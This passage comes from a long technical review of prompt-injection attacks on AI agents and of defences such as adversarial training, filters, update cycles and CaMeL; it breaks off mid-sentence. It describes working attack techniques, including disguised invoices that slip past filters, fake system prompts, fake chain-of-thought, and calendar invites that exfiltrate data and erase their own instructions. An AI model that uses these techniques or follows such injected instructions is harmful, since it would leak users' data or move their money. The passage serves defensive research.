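But attackers can learn from their attempts, which can raise their chance of success. A failed attempt can show what the agent noticed, and a successful one can be reused. When Dziemian's team reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. After one success against Opus 4.5, the attacker's chance with the same text is therefore closer to 50% than to 0.5%.

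The attacker can also reuse that text on other people. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe an attacker who looks for a single injection $a$ that works across many users:

$$\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{(u,d)}\big[\text{success}(a, u, d)\big]$$

$u$ is a user's request and $d$ is the private data in that user's conversation. The attacker can see neither, so the search uses invented conversations. The min-max objective lets the attacker pick a different injection for each task, but here one injection has to work for all of them. Such an injection is harder to find, but the attacker has to run the search only once. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash, a highly successful injection cost less than $10 to produce. If it works on half of all users, 10,000 emails could compromise 5,000 agents, so a developer should worry more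 about the best injection an attacker can find than about the average one.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The best-known test of adaptive attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published in October 2025. They attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally reported an ASR near zero:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, for instance by marking text or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted data.
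- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that screen text.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker, choosing whichever they expected to work best on each defence. A gradient method chose tokens using the target's gradients, but the researchers trusted it so little that they ran it only against RPO. A reinforcement-learning attacker started with the methods section of the defence's paper, proposed an injection, and revised it over five rounds using the result and a score. An evolutionary search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite the most promising injections, with up to 800 queries to the target per task. The fourth kind of attacker was human, with over 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

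The table gives some of the results of the search on AgentDojo. The search used 80 combinations of user task and attack goal, and a combination counts as broken if at least one query succeeded.

| Agent | Defence | Benign utility | ASR, static attack | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
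| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 57% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta-SecAlign training | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None added | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Meta-SecAlign's training cut the success rate of the static attack by six sevenths but barely lowered that of the search. The median number of queries the search needed rose from 14 to 37, which makes little difference to an attacker who can automate it.

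The other two training-based defences did no better. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded every time against StruQ, where its goal was to make the model print a fixed phrase, and against Circuit Breakers, which is meant to block jailbreaks. It usually succeeded by making its text look like a system prompt.

GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack without any added defence, so a developer who used static attacks to test a new filter on it would have got a perfect result even if the filter did nothing. The search still broke it on 75% of the tasks, compared with 96% for Meta-SecAlign, so whatever training OpenAI gave the model probably helped.

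These results are strong evidence against adversarial training on a fixed set of attacks, but they don't show how an agent trained against a learning attacker, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was, would have fared. Meta-SecAlign's training attacks came from templates and did not respond to the model as it learned. The researchers contrast this with image classifiers, where adversarial training produced real robustness only when it searched for new attacks during training. They also noticed no completely new strategy among the search's attacks, which used fake system logs, false completions, other languages and encodings. All of these were already public, so Meta-SecAlign fell to attacks that its developers could have anticipated.

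On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the human attackers collectively broke all 29 and the search broke 69%. This comparison favors the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of hundreds of people succeeded, while the search ran only once per scenario. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual human attempts failed, and only 0.2% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching.

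### Attacking Gemini again after training

Shi and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had access to something the other researchers lacked, a leading company's model before and after adversarial training. They used three automated methods to write injections:

- TAP has a language model rewrite the injection repeatedly.
- Actor-critic has one model propose injections and another suggest improvements.
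- Beam search adds random tokens to an injection and keeps those that make success more likely.

Another model generated thousands more injections from the successful ones. To get good answers for fine-tuning, the researchers added a warning to the prompt and kept the responses in which the model ignored the injection and did the user's task. They combined this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and Google used the procedure to develop Gemini 2.5.

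Adversarial training appeared to work very well against old attacks. A set of 1,799 prompts with injections written for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% against Gemini 2.5. The researchers then reran the attack methods on Gemini 2.5 itself. The attacker aimed to steal a passport number from the conversation, either by email or through a shared calendar event. The training had covered the email tool but not the calendar.

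| Tool | Attack method | ASR, Gemini 2.0 | ASR, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

Each figure is the share of unseen conversations in which the method's best injection worked. The figures fell by 47 percentage points on average, but most of that drop came from beam search, whose attacks end in gibberish. For the two methods that write fluent text, the average drop was 29 points. TAP found its best injections in 2,160 queries on each tool, fewer than it needed for Gemini 2.0, so the training didn't slow it down.

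The comparison could understate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 is more capable than 2.0 and Shi's team had noticed that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. The training might look more effective if the comparison were with an untrained Gemini 2.5. The comparison could also overstate the effect, because the test used the same three methods that had produced the training attacks. The researchers concede that they don't know how well the training protects against any other method.

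In the worst case, adding a warning to the prompt protected the model more than the training did. When the researchers added an instruction after the untrusted text not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate on the calendar task fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%. The researchers suspect that the warning suits this simple test unusually well, and it would also hinder users who do want to share private data.

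### What 464 people found

Dziemian's competition tested 13 models against attackers who had no connection to any developer's training. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered coding, computer use and other tools. In 32 of them, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. That rule is stricter than AgentDojo's, which counts an attack whether or not the user would notice.

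Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of attempts, and participants broke it in every scenario. The rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. General ability explained little of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score almost equally on graduate-level science questions, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to each company's training. This is plausible, but they did not test any model with and without that training.

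The most vulnerable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from the family Google had hardened, which reflects poorly on adversarial training. Part of the reason was computer use, where the model worked from screenshots and attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time. Google's published tests had dealt mostly with text. But attacks still succeeded 8.9% of the time when the model used ordinary tools.

Attacks kept succeeding at a roughly steady rate against every model, so even the best models showed no sign of running out of weaknesses. Many models shared some of these weaknesses. One template, in which the agent was told that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes in wording. One participant wrote every version. The most successful of 27 broader strategies was the fake chain of thought, which OpenAI's attacker GPT-Red also used against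 GPT-5.1.

To measure transfer, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while attacks that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests only with attacks borrowed from weaker models will therefore overestimate how robust their own model is. Attacks that break the most robust model will probably often work on other models too.

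The rules gave participants some advantages over a real attacker. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call to target. But they could place only one injection and couldn't follow it up during the run. The results are also becoming outdated. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the competition five times between early 2026 and August.

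### How AutoDojo writes attacks for a given defence

Competitions are expensive, and nobody can rerun the same people on next month's model. *AutoDojo* automates the adaptation. Its attacker doesn't know which defence it faces and learns only how often each injection succeeds. Suppose the goal is to redirect a payment, and the attacker can edit a bill that the agent will read:

1. The software tests a few existing injections on the defended agent and ranks them on a leaderboard.
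2. A language model reads the leaderboard and guesses why some injections did better and what type of defence is active.
3. The model writes one new injection. It can revise a leading entry, combine two, or switch strategy if recent changes haven't helped.
4. The software tests the new injection on every user task that involves reading that bill, counts the successes, and adds the result to the leaderboard.

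Steps 2 to 4 run six times. Counting successes across several user tasks suits an attacker who plants one injection and waits for any user to encounter it. The count also gives the search more information than a single yes or no would.

On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every static attack but let through 28.0% of AutoDojo's adaptive attacks. The attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4% with another filter, DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% with Protect AI. In one PIGuard case, the static attack put an urgent instruction in a bill, and the filter deleted most of it. AutoDojo's version was an ordinary-looking invoice that named the attacker's account as the new payee. PIGuard let it through because no sentence looked like an instruction, and the agent paid the attacker.

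This disguise works best when the user lets the document decide what the agent should do. With PIGuard in place, AutoDojo succeeded 54.2% of the time on tasks where the user named no action and 17.3% of the time where the user specified everything. Defences that restrict what the agent may do held up much better. With DRIFT, which checks each action against a plan, the attack success rate rose only from 2.6% to 6.4%.

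More information sometimes made the attacker less successful. When the researchers revealed PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, ASR fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because the attacking model focused on getting past the filter and its injections became less effective at steering the agent. Doubling the search to 12 rounds raised ASR only to 30.8%.

None of the ten defences in the AutoDojo study trains the agent itself, so the study provides little evidence about adversarial training. CoDeL's trained agent was tested against AutoDojo's attacks, but that agent was a small model working on familiar tasks.

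### What the companies report

Companies now publish injection results when they release a model, and some state the number of attempts. The table combines figures from system cards, company tests and secondhand accounts of both. The figures for Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini appeared in earlier sections.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (apparently) | Computer use, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% |
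| Same | Computer use, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Same | Computer use, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Same | Coding, safeguards on or off | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 150 | 40% |

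The rows for Opus 4.6 come from Superalign, and those for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from Digital Applied (2026). "Safeguards" are protections the company adds around the model, such as classifiers that detect injections. They are part of what customers use, but a test with safeguards on can't show how much the model itself has learned.

Each company's newer models generally do better than its older ones. Anthropic reported that when Claude Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, it had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, notes a further improvement. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

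Comparisons across the table are much less reliable. The same model's ASR went from 0% on coding to 78.6% on computer use, a bigger gap than any between companies. The apparent rise in coding ASR from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 2.09% for the later Opus 4.8 may only reflect stronger attacks. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5's resistance partly on a new benchmark, so results aren't fully comparable even across one company's cards.

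It also matters whether a success rate counts single attempts or scenarios. Fable 5's 0.41% would be excellent as the share of scenarios that fell within 200 attempts, but if it is the share of single attempts that succeeded, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. The same ambiguity can make two competitions appear to disagree. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports ASRs near 100% across many models, while Dziemian's are all below 9%, presumably because the earlier figure counts scenarios that somebody eventually broke.

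The three Gray Swan rows are the closest to a fair comparison, because one outside firm ran all the tests and allowed 15 attempts in each. They suggest that Opus 5 resists injections better than GPT-6 Astra, but Gray Swan keeps collecting new attacks, so the two models may have faced different ones.

### What a fair test needs

Testing how an agent copes with attacks its developer didn't anticipate requires attacks from an outside source. Changing the tool or the wording isn't enough if the same method generated both the training and test attacks, as in the Gemini study. Human competitors and attacker models from other companies are good outside sources. The PIPETTE and CoDeL tests partly met this requirement by using search methods or benchmarks that weren't used in training.

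The tester should also keep running the old, static attacks. Shi and colleagues tried three attack methods on eight defences for Gemini 2.0, and in 8 of the 24 combinations, injections written for the undefended model worked better than injections adapted to the defence. They suspect that some defences mislead the search for effective injections without making the agent safer. If an adaptive attack does worse than a static one, the attacker has probably failed to adapt.

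A published ASR should come with the number of attempts per scenario, the number of separate searches or people, and what they could see after each failure. The number of separate searches matters in its own right. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, but results varied a lot from run to run, so four new searches of 200 queries might find more attacks than a single search of 800. Plotting the share of broken scenarios against the number of attempts would show whether success was levelling off, which a single percentage can't.

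Utility has to be measured on the same agent that was attacked, with the same defences switched on. PIGuard looks like the strongest of the added defences in the table of search results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut benign utility from 74% to 39%. The evidence on Gemini 2.5's usefulness after training is thinner. Shi's team cite its high score on a public chat leaderboard, where people vote for the answers they prefer. That score doesn't show whether the agent still summarises an inbox when one of the emails contains an attack.

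## Why must training be repeated, and how does an update cycle work?

An agent's weights stay the same until the developer updates them, while attackers, tools and models keep changing. Some of these changes expand $S$, the set of attacks that the threat model allows. Others only make attackers better at finding attacks already in $S$.

### What changes after training ends

Attackers learn by watching how a defence responds. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model attacked nine defence configurations and revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all the planted secrets within 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer. An attacker who learns this way mostly finds tricks that were already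 in $S$.

New tools and permissions enlarge $S$. ChatGPT Atlas, the browser with a built-in agent that OpenAI released in October 2025, can click buttons as well as read pages. Soon after the launch, according to Fortune (2025), one user showed that a web page could exploit the ability to click by hiding a "copy to clipboard" action in a button. This attack wouldn't work on an agent that can only read pages.

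When a developer replaces the base model, the new model lacks the old one's adversarial training until the developer repeats it, and it may have different weaknesses. OpenAI found that attacks often fail to transfer between models, so attacks collected on the old model are only a partial guide to the new one.

Finally, better models make strong attacks easier to produce. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, trained several attackers to write jailbreaks against the same defended chatbot. An ordinary model with 7 billion parameters succeeded on 8% of harmful requests. A reasoning model of the same size reached 52%, and one twice as large reached 78%. Anyone who downloaded the newer models got a better attacker without having to invent a new method. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, report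 that an AI agent can cut the work of assembling an attack campaign from weeks to hours, although the agent is their own company's product.

The developer can retrain before adding a tool or replacing the model, because it decides when to release those changes. It gets no warning when attackers learn a new trick or get a better model.

### How much have real attacks changed?

The best measurements come from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds billions of web pages a month. Google searched several snapshots for phrases typical of injections, had Gemini judge whether each match was a real injection, and checked the results by hand. In April 2026 it reported that malicious injections had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. They would triple in a year at that pace, but three months is a short period and Google didn't publish the counts behind the percentage.

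Most of what Google found was harmless or commercial, such as pranks, requests that AI assistants recommend a business, and notices telling AI systems to stay away. The few attempts to steal data were crude. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 snapshot and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections. Only 13 of these were designed to steal data. Thousands were defensive, meant to stop AI companies from reusing a site's content or to expose bots posing as people.

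These injections were also repetitive and old. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. Among the pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. They seldom worked, either. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise affected pages, the small models obeyed the injection 8% of the time if they received the page as plain text. Across all page formats, the commercial models obeyed 0.6% of the time. (The models had no tools, so this test can't show what an agent would have done.)

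Both studies looked for familiar phrases, so their results are weak evidence that a developer has little need to hurry. Khodayari and colleagues started from 3,963 such phrases, many of them variants of "ignore previous instructions", which almost guaranteed their finding that 99% of the injections tried to override the model's task directly. Their search would have missed an ordinary-looking invoice with the attacker's account number on it, the kind of attack that got past a filter in the AutoDojo tests. A site can also show its injection only to AI agents and serve the archive's crawler a clean page.

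Security companies report more purposeful attacks, though they also sell protection against them. Palo Alto Networks published an early case in Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes it as a scam page with hidden text meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the page as an advertisement. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that Zscaler, another security company, found sites that tried to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

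Proofpoint's own evidence comes from criminal forums, where sellers were advertising injection tools in July 2026 from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. In Proofpoint's calendar example, the invitation appeared in the victim's calendar before they had accepted it, so an agent asked to summarise the week would read it. Proofpoint also wrote that criminals had not yet shifted to attacking AI systems on a large scale, probably because deceiving people still works so well, and this is more credible because the company would profit from alarm about such attacks.

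Press coverage makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) relies on Proofpoint's data. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* combines Google's study with one from Forcepoint, which also sells security products.

Real attacks increased from a low base between late 2025 and mid-2026, and sellers were starting to package them for email and calendars. To decide how often to retrain, a developer would need to know how often someone discovers a new strategy that works against a well-trained agent, but none of these sources measures that.

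### One full cycle: the Atlas update of December 2025

When Atlas launched, OpenAI's security chief said that the company had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. Two months later, OpenAI described a complete update, which started with an attack that its own attacker model had found:

1. OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning to write injections against the browser agent.
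2. Before settling on an injection, the attacker sent drafts to a simulator. The simulator ran the agent on each draft and returned a full record of its reasoning and actions, which the attacker used to revise the draft.
3. The attacker found a new class of injections that worked. OpenAI also saw strategies that had appeared neither in its tests with human attackers nor in outside reports.
4. OpenAI retrained the agent against its best attackers, giving priority to attacks that the agent was failing to resist.
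5. It shipped the new version of the model to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. Records of successful attacks can also show where to improve monitoring or the safety instructions in the model's input.

In OpenAI's example, the attacker put a malicious email in the user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this task, the agent read the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

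OpenAI's attacker had access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. That reasoning could show, for example, that the agent had nearly obeyed an injection but found the sender's address suspicious. GPT-Red later used the same approach with far more computing power.

OpenAI published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell whether the update stopped nearly all of the new attacks or only some. OpenAI also left out how well the agent performs when it isn't under attack, the size of the new attack class, and the dates on which it found the attacks and shipped the fix. The most useful missing result would be how often the attacker succeeded after being trained again, this time against the updated agent. In Google's tests of Gemini 2.5, old injections mostly failed, but a new search still found some that worked.

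*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a similar cycle for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and Google's other office products. Google learns of new attacks from employees, automated searches, outside researchers, who are paid rewards, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check that it isn't a duplicate, and add it to a catalogue. A generator then produces variants, which Google divides between training and testing. Google measures an improvement by running simulated attacks on its products with and without the new defence.

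This design makes it easy to tell which defence caused an improvement. But a test on variants of known attacks is weak evidence of how well the defences will work against newly discovered ones. Gavish reports that training has lowered attack success without making Gemini less efficient, but gives no success rates.

When an attack is urgent, Google can change a central set of rules without waiting to retrain the model. The new rules might block a text pattern or forbid a certain sequence of tool calls, and they take effect sooner than a new model could. Such a fix is narrow, since an attacker may only need to reword the attack to get past a blocked pattern, but it gives the developer time to retrain.

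### How long is an agent exposed?

A simple model shows how much the speed of the cycle matters. Suppose new classes of attack that work on the email agent appear at random, one every 30 days on average, and the developer takes 20 days to find and fix each one. These numbers are invented. If $\lambda$ is the number of new classes per day and $d$ is the number of days each stays open, then an average of $\lambda d$ classes are open at any moment. Here that is 20/30, or about 0.67. The number of open classes follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the chance that at least one is open:

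$$1 - e^{-\lambda d} = 1 - e^{-20/30} \approx 49\%$$

Cutting the response time to 10 days lowers this to 28%. Other changes have these effects:

| Situation | Average gap between new classes | Days each stays open | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 days | 20 | 49% |
| Developer responds twice as fast | 30 days | 10 | 28% |
| Developer and attackers both twice as fast | 15 days | 10 | 49% |
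| Developer fixes half the classes before attackers find them | 60 days | 20 | 28% |
| Developer does that and responds twice as fast | 60 days | 10 | 15% |
| Developer responds almost at once | 30 days | 1.5 | 5% |

Halving the response time does not reduce the agent's exposure if better models let attackers find new classes of attack twice as often. If detecting the attack takes half of the 20 days, the agent is exposed 28% of the time even with an instant fix.

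The model assumes that new classes appear independently and at a steady rate, that the developer can work on any number at once, and that every fix is complete and permanent. Each class counts as open from the day an attacker could first use it, whether or not anyone does. The percentages therefore measure the opportunity for attack, and actual harm could be much rarer.

Discoveries may also come in bursts. Constantin reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026. They attacked different products, so this doesn't give a rate for any one agent. If discoveries do cluster, an agent would spend more time with no open classes, but during a burst it would have several at once, and the developer might not be able to fix them all in 20 days.

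The assumption that fixes are permanent is probably the weakest, because an update can undo earlier training. Suppose one update in five reopens an old class, which again takes 20 days to find and fix. Each new class then leads to an average of 25 days of exposure, and the 49% rises to 57%.

### Forgetting old defences

The forgetting that occurs in co-training can also happen over months of product updates. Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *COPA*, measured forgetting by training Llama-3.1-8B on nine kinds of injection, one after another. Their measure is called backward transfer:

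$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{j=1}^{T-1} \big(m_{T,j} - m_{j,j}\big)$$

$T$ is the number of kinds of injection, here nine. $m_{j,j}$ is the share of attacks of kind $j$ that the model resists just after training on them, and $m_{T,j}$ is the share it resists at the end of the whole sequence. If the model resisted 95% of completion attacks just after training on them and 72% at the end, that kind would contribute −0.23 to the sum.

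COPA tries to limit forgetting in two ways. It freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones, a technique known as LoRA. It also replays old attacks alongside the new ones, from a store of 60 examples. Each example contains an attack $x$, a safe response $y_s$ and an unsafe response $y_u$. The method computes a margin,

$$m = \log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_u \mid x)$$

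which is low or negative when the model is likely to give the unsafe response. It then replays examples with a probability proportional to $e^{-m/\eta}$, where $\eta$ controls how strongly it favours low margins. With $\eta$ at 1, it would replay an example with a margin of −1 about 20 times as often as one with a margin of 2. It recalculates the margins before each new kind of attack, since training may have weakened an old defence in the meantime.

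| Training | ASR | Backward transfer | Average resistance during the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 3.5% | +0.028 | 85.0% |
| COPA with random replay | 16.3% | +0.003 | 60.0% |
| COPA with DPO instead of GRPO | 33.5% | −0.231 | 62.6% |

The last column shows the model's average resistance, over the nine stages, to every kind of attack it had met so far. The version trained with DPO also updated only the added weights, but it lost 23 percentage points of resistance to earlier attacks, so limiting updates to those weights wasn't enough to prevent forgetting. Sood and colleagues suggest that GRPO did better because it trains on the model's current responses, so it can correct a defence that has started to weaken.

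A model can have a good backward transfer score and still resist attacks poorly. Random replay scored +0.003, which suggests almost no forgetting, but its average resistance was the lowest of the three. A model that never learns to resist an attack has no resistance to lose, so a developer needs to look at both numbers.

These results are for small models without tools, on one sequence of attacks from one benchmark. When Sood and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral and Qwen models, the worst backward transfer was −0.052, so the method doesn't always prevent forgetting. They also don't report a version that updated all the weights, so we can't tell how much LoRA helped.

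Wang, Qin and colleagues prevent later updates from eroding earlier ones by going back to the original model each time. After each round of attacks on their chatbot, they train that model on the successful jailbreaks they have collected. The drawback is that each retraining has to cover a growing collection. But a developer who replaces the base model has to start over anyway, and can use the same collection.

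The attacker had up to eight tries at each of 100 harmful requests. It succeeded on 73 of the requests against the original model and on four after the first retraining. Further training of the attacker raised the number to nine, and the second retraining lowered it to seven. The attacker's approach also changed. Fiction and role-play fell from about a quarter of its successes in the first round to less than 5% in the second, while technical language and hypothetical questions became more common.

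Simple Adaptive Attack, a published jailbreak that the researchers had kept out of training, was much harder to stop. Judged by its standard rule-based check, it succeeded 100% of the time against the original model, 96% after the first round and 38% after the second. A developer who tested only with the in-house attacker would have thought the work was nearly finished after one round.

### Lost utility and regression testing

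An update can also damage abilities unrelated to security. In Wang, Qin and colleagues' experiment, the average score on 11 tests of general ability barely changed, from 56.2% to 56.3%, because gains on some tests, such as recognising hate speech, offset losses on others. The score for following precise instructions fell from 60.1% to 54.1%, and the score on school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 68.5%. For an agent, the six-point drop in following instructions could matter more than all the gains.

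Sood and colleagues' evidence on utility is weaker. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, their model scored 30% before training and 31% after. Guessing would get about 25% on its four-choice questions, so a loss of ability could lower the score only slightly. The test also doesn't measure whether an agent can still finish a task with tools.

Developers catch such damage with regression tests, which check that a new version still does what the old one did. Rare failures take many runs to detect. If an update raises the ASR of one old strategy from 1% to 3%, the developer needs about 770 attacked runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of statistical significance. Covering the 34 techniques in the PIAtlas taxonomy would take about 26,000 runs for every new version, not counting tests of ordinary tasks. A developer who wants to ship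 a fix within days may have to run smaller tests and miss some of the damage.

Static attacks are useful for this job, because if an old injection starts working again, something has gone wrong.

### Learning from a few examples

Developers can respond faster if they don't need thousands of real attacks to learn from. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a defence could learn from one example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model summarised the strategy behind each example, then wrote attacks in the same style for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. The researchers used the results, along with harmless messages, to fine-tune a separate classifier that screens messages before they reach the chatbot.

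The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks that used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions of those strategies. For example, one strategy hid requests in a simple cipher, and its altered version used Morse code. Attackers who make such changes would therefore succeed far more often than those who reuse the original strategy.

Averaged over both kinds of test, 12% of attacks succeeded when the classifier trained only on copies of the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set, which included the generated attacks. Using a stronger model to write the generated attacks also helped, though less consistently. The 2026 Workspace cycle follows the same pattern of finding an attack, writing variants and retraining.

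Peng and colleagues updated a classifier, which is quicker than changing the chatbot's own weights and less likely to damage its other abilities. Their results don't show that an agent could learn as much from one example. They also chose the altered versions in advance, so no attacker was studying the new defence and designing around it.

A developer can rely on reacting fast to new attacks only if it notices them quickly, updates the system quickly, and each failure does little harm. The last condition is easier to meet for a chatbot than for an agent. If a chatbot needs a long conversation to help someone do serious harm, the developer may have time to step in. An agent can send the user's tax documents to a stranger in one step, and a later update can't undo that.

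### Attacks that nobody observes

A developer can't react to an attack that nobody reports, and a successful injection may leave no sign in the agent's reply. One of the calendar invitations that Proofpoint found contains instructions for the agent to upload data and then delete those instructions, which would remove the evidence.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses ten months of dated chatbot conversations to test two ways of keeping up with new jailbreaks with less human help. The first is a detector that trains on human-labelled data from the first month, then retrains on its own labels. It matched a detector trained on correct labels throughout. The method worked for the jailbreaks in that collection, but if the detector labels a new kind of attack as harmless, it will then train on that error.

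The second method looks for attacks the detector might not recognise. It separates the reusable part of a suspicious prompt from the harmful request, then tests whether that part can make a model produce harmful answers. A developer could do something similar for injections by running suspicious emails or web pages on a copy of the agent with fake accounts. This could identify attacks with unfamiliar wording by their effect, but the developer would still need a way to flag suspicious emails and pages for testing.

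If a developer's own attacker finds a weakness first, the developer can train against it without waiting for a real attack. OpenAI presents this as the main purpose of the Atlas cycle, and imitating attacks seen in the wild as an additional use. In the exposure model, finding half of the attack classes early helped as much as responding twice as fast. Early discovery helps more than a faster response when an agent can do irreversible damage, because nobody has to be harmed before the developer learns of the weakness.

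An attacker model can anticipate attacks only if it searches in the right places. When the agent gets access to a calendar, for example, the developer has to give the attacker model the same access before the release. OpenAI began hardening Atlas long before its launch, but users still found working injections soon afterward.

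## Which protections do not depend on having foreseen the attack?

Adversarial training makes an injection less likely to work, but it doesn't change what the attacker gains when one does. Limiting the agent's actions reduces the damage from a successful injection, though the model remains just as easy to fool.

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent can issue refunds, and 1,000 attackers each send it an injection asking for $2,000. If training has cut the success rate to 0.1%, about one attack works and the shop loses $2,000. If someone then finds a strategy that the training missed, and it works half the time, the same 1,000 attempts cost the shop $1 million. If the payment software rejects any refund above $50, each successful attack can take at most $50, so the losses fall to $50 and $25,000. A daily cap on all refunds would reduce the larger loss further. The $50 limit works even if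 nobody predicted the new strategy, but it also blocks refunds to honest customers who are owed more.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a similar comparison. Companies expect some customers to deceive their support staff, so they limit what any one employee can give away.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that only software outside the model can separate instructions from data. Their main precedent is SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Developers stopped it mainly by fixing the structure of each command before adding the user's text, rather than by getting better at detecting malicious text. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so training can't guarantee that a model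 will refuse injected instructions. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63.0% with 100. Later Claude models did much better on coding tasks, but their resistance still isn't guaranteed.

### How CaMeL handles the email task

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by the software developer Simon Willison, who explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

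CaMeL splits the agent's work between two language models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never receives an email or any other tool result. The reader processes untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only return a value, such as a summary or an address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and passes values between steps without showing them to the planner.

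With the email agent, a run goes like this:

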